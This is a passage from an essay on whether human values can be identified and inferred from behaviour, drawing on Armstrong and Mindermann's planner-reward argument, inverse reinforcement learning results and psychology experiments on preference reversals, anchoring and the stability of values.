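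Steven Byrnes had a different objection to the drug rush example. Some users say that a drug is hacking their brain, but others say they love it and want more. He thinks this is because people have feelings both about a thing and about the idea of themselves pursuing it. Someone who enjoys the drug will say "I want this" if they also like the thought of being someone who takes it, but will describe the craving as an intrusion if that thought feels bad, perhaps because of what other people would think. On this view, a person who says "my reward signals are faulty" is expressing another feeling, which may also come from outside, rather than identifying a fault as they would in a television.

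The essay's authors replied that this mostly fits their account. People include themselves in their models of the world, so they can attach one value to the drug and another to being a drug user. That allows for both feelings but doesn't explain why a drug rush should be the faulty signal for someone who is content with both the drug and being a user.

Another reader imagined a woman who has lost every reward signal and receives a controller that lets her program new ones. She would probably restore most of the old ones, which suggests that her values are more than a pattern in her rewards, since she would be using those values to choose the rewards. Wentworth and Lorell compared her to a company that loses its message database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. The database was still the original source of those copies. The comparison works if her memory of her values is just a copy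 of past rewards. But the man eating escamoles had adjusted his estimates using what he knew about ants and disgust, so at least some of what people remember about their values also comes from reasoning.

### Are values one thing?

Wentworth returned to the subject in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), where he admits that nobody knows what human values are, or even whether they are "A Thing at all". If they are, he thinks people can look for them by imagining things and noticing which ones they long for. His own examples include a great night of dancing and time alone on his balcony, looking at the city. He thinks loving connection outweighs everything else for many people, but that those who pursue only that may burn out and discover they care about other things too. So even if a person's values form a single structure, he doesn't expect that person to value only one thing.

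He distinguishes these values from goodness, his term for the messages people spread about what others should value. A gay man in a society that condemns him may feel ashamed of what he wants, but the shame doesn't usually stop him from wanting it.

Byrnes replied that the line is less clear than this. A twelve-year-old girl may adore a certain style of clothes because older girls wear it, and her enthusiasm is still real even though she absorbed it from them. Wentworth agreed. If the clothes themselves fill her with longing, they are among her values, wherever the longing came from. If she is really anxious about fitting in, she values being liked. Her friends could test this by finding out whether she still wears the clothes when she is home alone.

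Byrnes also thought that "desires" would be a better word for what Wentworth described. Another reader supported this with the example of taking groceries to a sick friend. The reader considered helping sick friends an important value but felt no longing to do it, only annoyance at the trip. This is close to Watson's distinction between what moves a person and what the person judges worth doing. A method that identifies values only by longing will miss values of this kind, unless the person longs for a later result, such as the friend's recovery.

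A reader raised a harder case by comparing the gay man with a heroin addict in a society that condemns both. Each longs for something that people around him call bad, so Wentworth's account seems to treat them alike. The reader thought they differed in an important way. The addict is right when he says he would rather not want heroin. If the gay man says the same about his desires, he is mistaken, because he has confused what other people want him to want with what he would want to want himself.

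Wentworth told a different reader that drugs such as heroin can overwrite a person's values. That seems to conflict with the earlier advice to treat a drug rush as a faulty signal. Both claims can be true if a single rush is a faulty signal and years of addiction change the person's values, as the compression test would suggest. But then an addict's wish that he didn't want heroin conflicts with his current values, unless that wish is part of them too.

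In *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, Wentworth says he means something other than preferences, goals, morals or emotions by "values", and that Byrnes has given "pretty compelling" arguments that his account isn't right yet. One repair would be to count both kinds of feeling Byrnes describes. The smoker enjoys his cigarette but hates to think of himself as a smoker. If one short valuation predicts both reactions and when he will try to quit, he has one set of values that includes a conflict. If predicting them takes two separate valuations, each with its own rewards and occasions, the compression test gives no reason to call one his values and the other a fault.

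## Can values be worked out from behaviour?

We usually have only a person's behaviour, including what they say, as evidence of what they value. This evidence is always incomplete, because nobody watches a friend all day or sees what he would do in a shipwreck. But even a complete record of what someone would do in every possible situation would not settle what they value, as the example of one woman's lunches shows.

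### Cake seven times in ten

A canteen offers cake or salad, and the woman picks cake 7 times in 10. Economists and programmers often model such choices with a formula that allows for mistakes but makes them rarer when more is at stake:

P(cake) = 1/(1 + exp(−*bD*)).

Here *D* is how much more she likes cake than salad, and *b* is how closely her choices follow her preferences. She picks at random if *b* is 0, and almost always picks what she prefers if *b* is very large. Setting the probability that she picks cake to 0.7 gives *bD* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. Her choices determine this product but not *b* or *D* separately, so a strong preference followed loosely can produce the same choices as a weak preference followed closely.

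| What she is like | *b* | *D* | *bD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses precisely, slightly prefers cake | 10 | 0.0847 | 0.847 |
| Chooses erratically, greatly prefers cake | 0.1 | 8.47 | 0.847 |
| Prefers salad, reliably acts against her liking | −1 | −0.847 | 0.847 |

A host who served cake every day would help the precise chooser slightly and the erratic one a lot, but would make the last woman worse off. Observing ten thousand more lunches would only make the host's estimate of the product more accurate.

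Part of this uncertainty is easy to remove. Suppose the canteen adds coins to the salad plate, and at £2 she picks each plate half the time. If she chooses as carefully as before, cake is worth £2 more to her than salad, so the host knows how strongly she prefers cake to salad, compared with how much she likes money. But the woman who acts against her likings could make the same choices if she also disliked money, and adding £2 made the salad only as appealing to her as the cake.

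Nothing in her lunches rules this out. We reject it because of what we already assume about people.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a *planner-reward pair*, written (*p*, *R*). The reward *R* gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns any reward into a *policy*, a complete list of what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more observation can't help.

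They begin by proving that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy for every reward. The smoker might want only to win an Olympic medal for figure skating, and have a planner that turns this desire into dentist visits and cigarettes on the balcony.

Some of the pairs that fit his behaviour are very simple but absurd. He might want nothing, with a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that follows the list. He might be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for the listed action, 0 for any other, and a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward. Or he might hate everything he does, with a reward of −1 for the listed action, 0 for any other, and a planner that always picks the lowest immediate reward.

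A machine acting for him should do very different things depending on which of these pairs is right. If he wants nothing, it can do anything. If he wants exactly what he does, it should leave him alone, and if he hates everything he does, it should stop him. The machine can't guarantee a good result by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure its *regret*, which is how much worse its actions turn out, according to a given reward, than the best available ones. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the machine does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the greatest regret it could have had.

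### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million bits long. Any pair that fits him also gives us his policy, because we can apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because a shorter pair plus the instruction would be a program for the policy of less than a million bits. But we can build each absurd pair from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 for the actions on this list". If these take 200 bits, an absurd pair is at most 300 bits longer than the shortest possible pair.

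The figures are invented, but the argument depends only on the instructions being short. Someone could design a programming language that made these instructions long, or that expressed a favourite pair in a single symbol, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but ordinary programming languages can express these instructions briefly.

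Reversing both the planner and the reward adds just as little complexity. They define the planner −*p* as the one that treats any reward as *p* would treat its opposite. So −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. Even if someone found the right account of what the smoker wants, the exact opposite account would be about as simple.

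Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if we also count the program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, as some people had suggested, would exclude the absurd pairs above, but it would still allow us to use one absurd pair for half of the situations and another for the rest.

So simplicity can't exclude the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would even favour them, because a sensible pair is much more complex. A sensible pair has to describe people's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to treat this effect as a mistake and specify its size for each good. The absurd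 pairs contain no such detail, because they make a person always right, always wrong, or indifferent.

The conjecture is open to doubt, because the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour might itself work by representing what he wants and how he pursues it. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because they would have to contain it. Showing that the sensible pair is complex doesn't rule this out, since the smoker's behaviour is complex too. But even if the sensible pair is shortest, the reversed pair would be only a few bits longer, and such a small difference might disappear in another programming language.

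The sensible and absurd pairs never make different predictions about the smoker, because his policy already includes what he would do in every experiment. In a similar trick in physics, the law "everything happens as on this list" fits every event so far, but physicists can reject it because it doesn't predict the result of an experiment nobody has done.

### Unlimited data and unlimited computing power

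Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a thought experiment rather than a theorem to explain why the problem is hard. Programmers have unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. They only have to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

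Making a model's predictions more accurate, as programmers normally do, won't solve this problem, because even a perfect model would only let a machine imitate the smoker. To do better than he does, the machine also needs a model of his mistakes. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" because the machine would use it to determine which parts of the smoker's behaviour to correct and which to respect. But the table doesn't label any action as a mistake, and a more accurate table wouldn't either.

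Existing models mostly treat mistakes as random noise, as the cake formula does. Christiano thinks this works for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and the noise is roughly random, but is unlikely to work for designing a city. He also doubts that cognitive science will supply the missing standard. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would probably be something like having descendants, which isn't what people mean when they ask what someone wants. Or scientists might reply that the question was not well defined.

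### What interpreters take for granted

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described a similar problem in translation. He imagined a linguist who hears a villager say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to suit either meaning. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the villagers were disposed to say. The linguist can make a bad translation of one word fit by translating another word differently, just as an observer can make a bad guess about someone's wants fit their behaviour by assuming a different planner.

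Donald Davidson thought that interpreters start by assuming that people are mostly right and mostly reasonable, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Suppose a man watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. If his eyesight is good and the boat is close, a charitable interpreter would favour the second explanation. Davidson thought interpreters had to be charitable, because if someone seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think he had beliefs at all.

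In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how to work out, from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposed several principles for doing this. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. Another is that they should mostly be the ones he ought to have, by our standards, given the life he has led. Lewis later gave an example of a desire that this second principle excludes. We assume that people want a long life. We don't assume that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case want to live for an even number of weeks.

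Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*, which include beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, which would be impossible from observation and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions would let researchers infer the rest from enough data.

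Charity easily excludes the pair in which the smoker hates everything he does. It helps much less with his evening cigarette, because a mostly reasonable person could still be making a mistake about that. People's assumptions also differ at this level. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another study, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

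Lewis was more hopeful. He believed that if two quite different interpretations satisfied every known principle perfectly, there must be another principle still to find, but he gave no proof of this.

### When the model is nearly right

If we assume a particular planner, the search for the reward is called *inverse reinforcement learning* in computer science, and some results are encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a version of the cake formula for long series of choices. They proved that if a person chooses in this way, any two rewards that fit her behaviour rank all her possible policies in the same order. This holds even if the observer is wrong about *b*, as long as *b* is positive.

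Mistakes make it easier to work out values from behaviour. A woman who always takes the best option shows which one is best, but Skalse and Abate confirmed that her choices generally don't reveal the whole ranking. The woman in the canteen takes salad 3 times in 10, which also shows how close it comes to the best option.

Other errors are more serious, such as being wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Suppose the woman takes one slice of cake today over two tomorrow. Two slices are worth twice as much to her as one, but a day's delay multiplies their value by 0.4, so they count for only 0.8 of a slice. An observer who assumes that she multiplies by 0.9 will conclude that two slices are worth less than 1.12 times as much to her as one, and that she hardly cares about the second.

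That observer was badly wrong about her patience, but even a small error of this kind can have a large effect. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2024, although in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) they had expected the effect to be small. For the 2024 proof, they measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error about discounting, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

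This is because a reward can contain large entries that cancel out. Suppose the woman gets 990 points for entering the park and loses 1,000 when she leaves an hour later. If an hour's delay multiplies values by 0.99, the loss counts as 990 when she decides whether to go. The two entries then cancel, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether they exist. But if a machine used the same reward with a factor of 0.98, the loss would count as 980 and each visit would bring a net gain of 10 points. If lunch were worth only 1 point, the machine would send her to the park instead of to lunch.

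Nobody thinks people have hidden entries like these. The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible rewards, and the 2022 paper notes that such cases can disappear if we consider only some kinds of reward. Lewis would have excluded this case for the same reason as the even number of weeks. Excluding it is sensible, but relies on another assumption about people that we can't get from their behaviour.

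The observer can also go wrong by misunderstanding how the world works, or by applying a reward that fits past behaviour to a new situation. Suppose a café sells a surprise dessert that is chocolate half the time and lemon otherwise, and the woman can't choose which she gets. Her purchases show only what the dessert is worth to her on average, say 3 points. Chocolate might be worth 6 and lemon nothing, or the other way round, or both might be worth 3. Which is true doesn't matter until the café starts serving lemon nine times in ten. The dessert is then worth 0.6, 5.4 or 3 points, and a machine can't work out from her past purchases whether to keep buying it.

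Better psychological models should reduce these errors in practice. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although experiments suggest that they don't. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors about rewards, and more accurate models led to smaller ones. But researchers can measure those errors only when they already know the true reward. With a real person they don't know it, so they have to decide which departures from the model are mistakes.

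### Not determined, or not there?

People could have values even if their behaviour doesn't determine what those values are, because behaviour leaves many real things undetermined. For example, two computer programs might both put any list of names in alphabetical order, one by repeatedly finding the earliest name left, the other by sorting each half of the list and merging them. Their output is always the same, but anyone who reads the code can see which method each one uses.

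To conclude that values don't exist because behaviour doesn't determine them, we must also assume that having a value is just behaving in certain ways. Quine assumed something close to this about meaning, so he thought the linguist's question had no answer, rather than one the linguist couldn't find. Someone who assumes it about values can still say that people have them. Dennett's intentional stance assumes that people mostly act sensibly on their desires, so it excludes the absurd pairs from the start. That leaves his dispute about Ella, in which two reasonable interpretations conflict.

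Most people think a person's values depend on what is going on inside her as well as on how she behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, so Bob can win only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding, and two opposite motives could explain why. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

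If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. So we can learn things from a system's internal workings that we can't learn from its actions, but only if we know what its parts represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and parts of the brain aren't labelled. When Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a human brain would help, Armstrong guessed that it wouldn't, unless someone also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

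We would need such a rule, but it could assume less than we have to assume when we have only behaviour. Consider the version in which the smoker hates everything he does. If his brain contains a signal that is strongest for whatever he goes on to choose, calling it hatred instead of desire changes only the name. The reversed story would differ in substance only if there were separate signs that he hates these things, such as distress, and a mechanism that turned his hatred into pursuit. Neuroscientists could look for both. The claim that he wants nothing would also be hard to defend if changing how his brain evaluated an outcome changed what he did to reach it.

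Brain structure is less helpful for deciding whether to call something a mistake. In a story psychologists like to tell, students looked interested whenever their professor moved to the left of the room and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the term he was giving his whole lecture from the left corner, without having noticed. Even if a scan showed exactly how his brain had learned this, we could still say that he preferred an attentive class and had found a way to get one, or that he had picked up a pointless habit, especially if he kept it with next year's students. People could choose different descriptions while agreeing on everything about his brain.

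### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than they can show by their actions, so an observer has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. His solution is based on the idea that some values generate others, which lets an observer infer the missing values with a Bayesian model of the person's mind, which weighs possible explanations by their probability.

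For example, if the smoker cares about his daughter and learns that the paint in her flat contains lead, he will probably want it removed, even if he has never thought about paint before. An observer who knows he cares about her can predict this without having seen him do anything similar. De Font-Reaulx thinks the widespread use of simple utility functions has hidden this structure, since a list of numbers assigned to outcomes doesn't show that one outcome matters because of another.

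This is a good reason to reject a pair in which the smoker wants exactly what he does at each moment. His wants would then be a long list of unrelated entries, and knowing a thousand of them wouldn't help us predict the next. A pair with a few central concerns explains why his wants fit together. But they would still fit together if we reversed them all. If he wanted his daughter to come to harm and always acted against his wants, he would want the paint left where it was, and so would have it removed. The observer has to assume that he mostly acts to get what he wants before using some of his wants to infer others.

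Even with that assumption, the method needs values to start from. The smoker's concern for his health implies that he should want to give up smoking. If he also values the pleasure of a cigarette after dinner, that implies he should want to keep a packet in the house. The observer can use De Font-Reaulx's approach to work out what follows from each, but still has to decide whether the pleasure is a value or a craving that interferes with one.

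## How stable are people's values when they are measured?

Evidence about the smoker's values has to stay the same for long enough to be useful, whatever an observer assumes about him. If he ranks his health first when his doctor asks and last when his brother asks, an observer cannot simply take either answer as what he values. Psychologists and economists have found that people do contradict themselves like this, sometimes within an hour, but also that people answer questionnaires about their values much as they did years before.

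### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

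Someone with a single set of preferences should ask more for the bet he would rather play. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and 83% never made the opposite reversal. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Their choices of the safer bet averaged about 3.1 whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

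| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Carelessness might seem to explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a student truly prefers one bet in each pair but makes mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *a* and *b* be the shares in the top row of the table, *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, and *p* the share of true preferences that favour the safer bet. The model then implies that

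*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*)/((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, so no *p* fits. The same calculation gives 0.27 and 0.30 for their two other experiments. Mistakes equally likely in either direction don't produce this pattern, so something must be biasing prices in favour of the long shot.

In one of those experiments, which used real money, fourteen students made each choice and set each price three times. Before the final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. When they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time, compared with only 11% for the opposite reversal.

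Lichtenstein and Slovic think people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Their remaining experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other bet's prize, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

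The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted. People reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet when the stakes were imaginary and 70% when they were real. The increase may mean little, because the percentages count only choices of the safer bet, and people made fewer of those for real money.

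However, Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996, in experiments that included repeated auctions. Collins and James attribute the reversals to the form of the question combined with some randomness in people's choices.

### A price that follows a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then wrote down the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer would count, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

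Students with higher numbers offered more for every product, even though the numbers were irrelevant. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16. The correlation between number and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the products. Yet the students agreed on the order, with over 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

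In another experiment, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. Everyone then named their price for hearing the sound for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. They had all just heard the sound, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the difference.

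Ariely and colleagues think a buyer usually starts with a range of acceptable prices instead of an exact one. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and someone asks if she would pay $25. Either answer fits her range, but if she says yes, she will remember it and offer more than $25 for a better bottle. Her later choices will be consistent with one another, and an economist could mistake them for the result of preferences she had all along.

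Other researchers have had mixed results with this experiment. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tested 78 students with random numbers from a computer and found no significant effect on what the students would pay for any of six products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, then ran new versions with 392 students and found a strong effect, near the middle of the range earlier studies reported.

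Maniadis and two colleagues repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and reported that it had failed to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A failed replication can be consistent with the original result when the new study is too small to distinguish the original effect from no effect.

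Perhaps people respond to a number only when they think it is informative. In one earlier study, 34% of participants said they had considered their social security number informative about the price. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results from studies of all kinds of numerical judgement. The groups who saw high and low numbers differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, but the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random or when people had money at stake. But Yoon and colleagues tried both social security numbers and random ones, and did not find that the procedure explained why earlier studies disagreed.

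The effect on prices is probably real but often smaller than the original experiment suggested. It also concerns how people put a price on something they like. A woman who can't say whether a keyboard is worth $16 or $56 to her may still know that she wants it more than the trackball.

### Defending the opposite opinion

Most people don't care much about keyboards, so experiments on moral opinions may be more relevant to values. These grew out of an earlier experiment in which the experimenters asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, handed them the chosen photograph, and asked them to explain the choice. In 3 of 15 trials, they secretly handed over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by citing features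 that only the rejected face had. The experimenters called this *choice blindness*.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with a paper questionnaire. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with each of twelve moral statements, such as one about whether governments should be free to monitor email. The form was on a clipboard. When the person turned the page, a slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it was permissible. The experimenter then asked the person to read out some of their answers and explain them.

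Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. This result is harder to dismiss than an odd price for a keyboard, because people usually regard their moral opinions as part of who they are.

But people can forget what they marked on a form and still have a view. Most people can think of reasons for and against surveillance, because they care about both privacy and safety. A person shown an answer that favored safety could sincerely defend it, because he already cared about safety. The experiment shows that how a person weighs the two on a particular question can be very unstable. It doesn't show that he would argue just as readily for something he cares nothing about, or that someone could trick the smoker into defending harm to his daughter.

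### Made when someone asks

Many psychologists conclude from such experiments that people construct preferences when asked for them, rather than looking up stored answers. On this view, a person's answer draws on whatever comes to mind, including the form of the question, a number he has just seen and what he remembers choosing before. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, who represents this view, says that they aren't anything until he calls them.

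Chater agrees with the last umpire and extends the view to motives, but a weaker version fits the evidence better. The students came up with their prices on the spot, but nearly all of them priced the keyboard above the trackball, so they must already have had something to base their prices on. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also preferred more money to less in both tasks, however they judged the odds.

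These experiments mostly measure preferences, and a value can explain many of a person's preferences without determining all of them exactly. A man who cares about his health still has to decide whether to run on Tuesday or swim on Wednesday, and seeing a leaflet might be enough to change his choice.

### The same questionnaire, years later

In a survey the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, people rate broad aims instead of particular options. They rate several dozen items, such as social justice, an exciting life and being healthy, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz groups most of the items into ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each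 person's average rating from their scores to show how much each value matters to them relative to the others.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. People who rate one value highly also tend to rate its neighbours highly and the values on the opposite side lower. Someone who wants excitement, for example, is less likely to put security first. Researchers have found roughly this arrangement in dozens of countries.

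Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) used a short survey of this kind to follow 3,962 New Zealanders, aged 25 to 75, for three years. People mostly kept their position relative to one another, so a person who cared more than most about tradition at the start usually still did at the end. The average scores also changed little.

Psychologists call this kind of stability *rank-order stability*. A high correlation across a group doesn't show that each person has stayed the same, and a low one doesn't show that people have changed much. Suppose four people score 3, 4, 5 and 6 for security, and after a burglary in their street they score 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1, although every one of them has changed. If all four instead score close to 5 both times and differ only by a few tenths, in a different order on each occasion, the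 correlation could be zero although hardly anyone has changed.

Researchers have to compare a person's scores with his own earlier ones to find out whether his values are constant. Anat Bardi and colleagues did this in 2009 and found that when someone came to care more about one value, he tended to care more about its neighbours on the circle too, and less about the values opposite. Some of the opposition comes from the method, because scores measured relative to a person's own average can't all rise together. But that doesn't explain why neighbouring values moved together.

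Major upheavals can also change values. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants gave less importance to power and achievement and more to security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

### Asking about risk and watching people take it

In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of willingness to take risks, which allows a direct comparison between questionnaires and observed choices. Some measures were questions about how readily people take risks or how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The rest were tasks with real money. In one, participants earned a little more with each pump of air into an on-screen balloon, but lost those earnings if it burst.

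Six months later, 109 of the participants took the measures again. The questionnaires gave much more stable results than the tasks. A general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted, mainly from the questionnaires, correlated at about 0.85 with itself over the six months. It was also related to risky activities people reported, including smoking. But the questionnaires and the tasks correlated only weakly, so someone who called himself a risk-taker was not much more likely to keep pumping the balloon.

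In 2025, Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 358 measures of risk preference, with data from 579,114 people. They too found that self-reports were more stable than behavioural tasks, though this varied with age and the kind of risk. Agreement between measures was low, so they doubted that the measures all measure the same thing.

This is awkward for anyone who trusts actions more than words. The smoker's answer to a question about risk might predict his answer next year better than his behaviour in a ten-minute game predicts his behaviour in the next one. But a stable measure doesn't always measure the right thing. For example, his shoe size is more stable than either but doesn't measure his attitude to risk.

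### Why both kinds of result can be true

People can be erratic from one occasion to the next and still differ from one another in stable ways. In 1979, Seymour Epstein argued for averaging measurements over many days, using daily records that students kept of their feelings and behaviour for several weeks. One day's record was often a poor guide to another day's, but averages over many days matched one another closely.

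William Fleeson showed the same thing in 2001 by having people report how they were behaving several times a day for two to three weeks. A typical person's behaviour ranged from very outgoing to very quiet, and varied almost as widely on the other traits he measured. But the people who were more outgoing on average in one part of the period were almost always more outgoing on average in the rest. Epstein and Fleeson were not studying values, but the arithmetic behind their results applies to any behaviour that partly depends on something lasting.

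Suppose a researcher scores how much care people take of their health each day, and one day's scores correlate with another's at 0.2. In the simplest model, each score is the sum of a lasting part, which differs between people, and a daily part, which depends on the weather, the company and so on. If the total variance is 1, the lasting part accounts for 0.2 of it and the daily part for 0.8. Averaging over 30 days leaves the lasting part as it was but divides the variance of the daily part by 30. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

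0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/30) ≈ 0.88.

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula. It is the one behind the earlier figures for averages of 20 acts, written differently.

If the daily parts follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, a woman whose lasting carefulness is one standard deviation above average will score higher than a woman of average carefulness on only about 64% of days. Over 30 days, she will have the higher average about 97% of the time. Someone who watched the two women on a single evening could easily conclude that they didn't really differ.

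But averaging removes only what varies from one occasion to the next. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students repeatedly made the same kind of reversal. If they had done both tasks thirty times, their average choices and average prices would each have been very stable but would still have disagreed with each other. The risk questionnaires and the balloon task may also disagree in this consistent way. More data would remove the noise from each, but for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, it wouldn't show which of them, if either, measures what a person wants.

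### A stable average is not yet a cause

A stable average may also have little to do with what a person cares about. The smoker might go to the dentist twice a year for thirty years because the receptionist books his next appointment before he leaves. But if he finds another dentist when the practice closes, her bookings were only part of the explanation.

Psychologists can test whether values have effects by trying to change them. In experiments published in 2014, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv had students spend about half an hour on exercises meant to make kindness seem more important to them. The students then rated benevolence higher and were more willing to volunteer to help others. This is some evidence that values affect behaviour, although the exercises may also have changed the students' mood or let them guess what the experimenters hoped to see.

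A further problem with questionnaires is that they may measure a stable self-image. If the smoker were asked every year how important it is to be healthy, he might always answer 7 because he thinks of himself as sensible, and his answers would be more consistent than his attempts to quit. Such answers still have some use, since a settled view of what matters can count as a person's values in Watson's sense if it has some influence on what he does.

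### How well values predict behaviour

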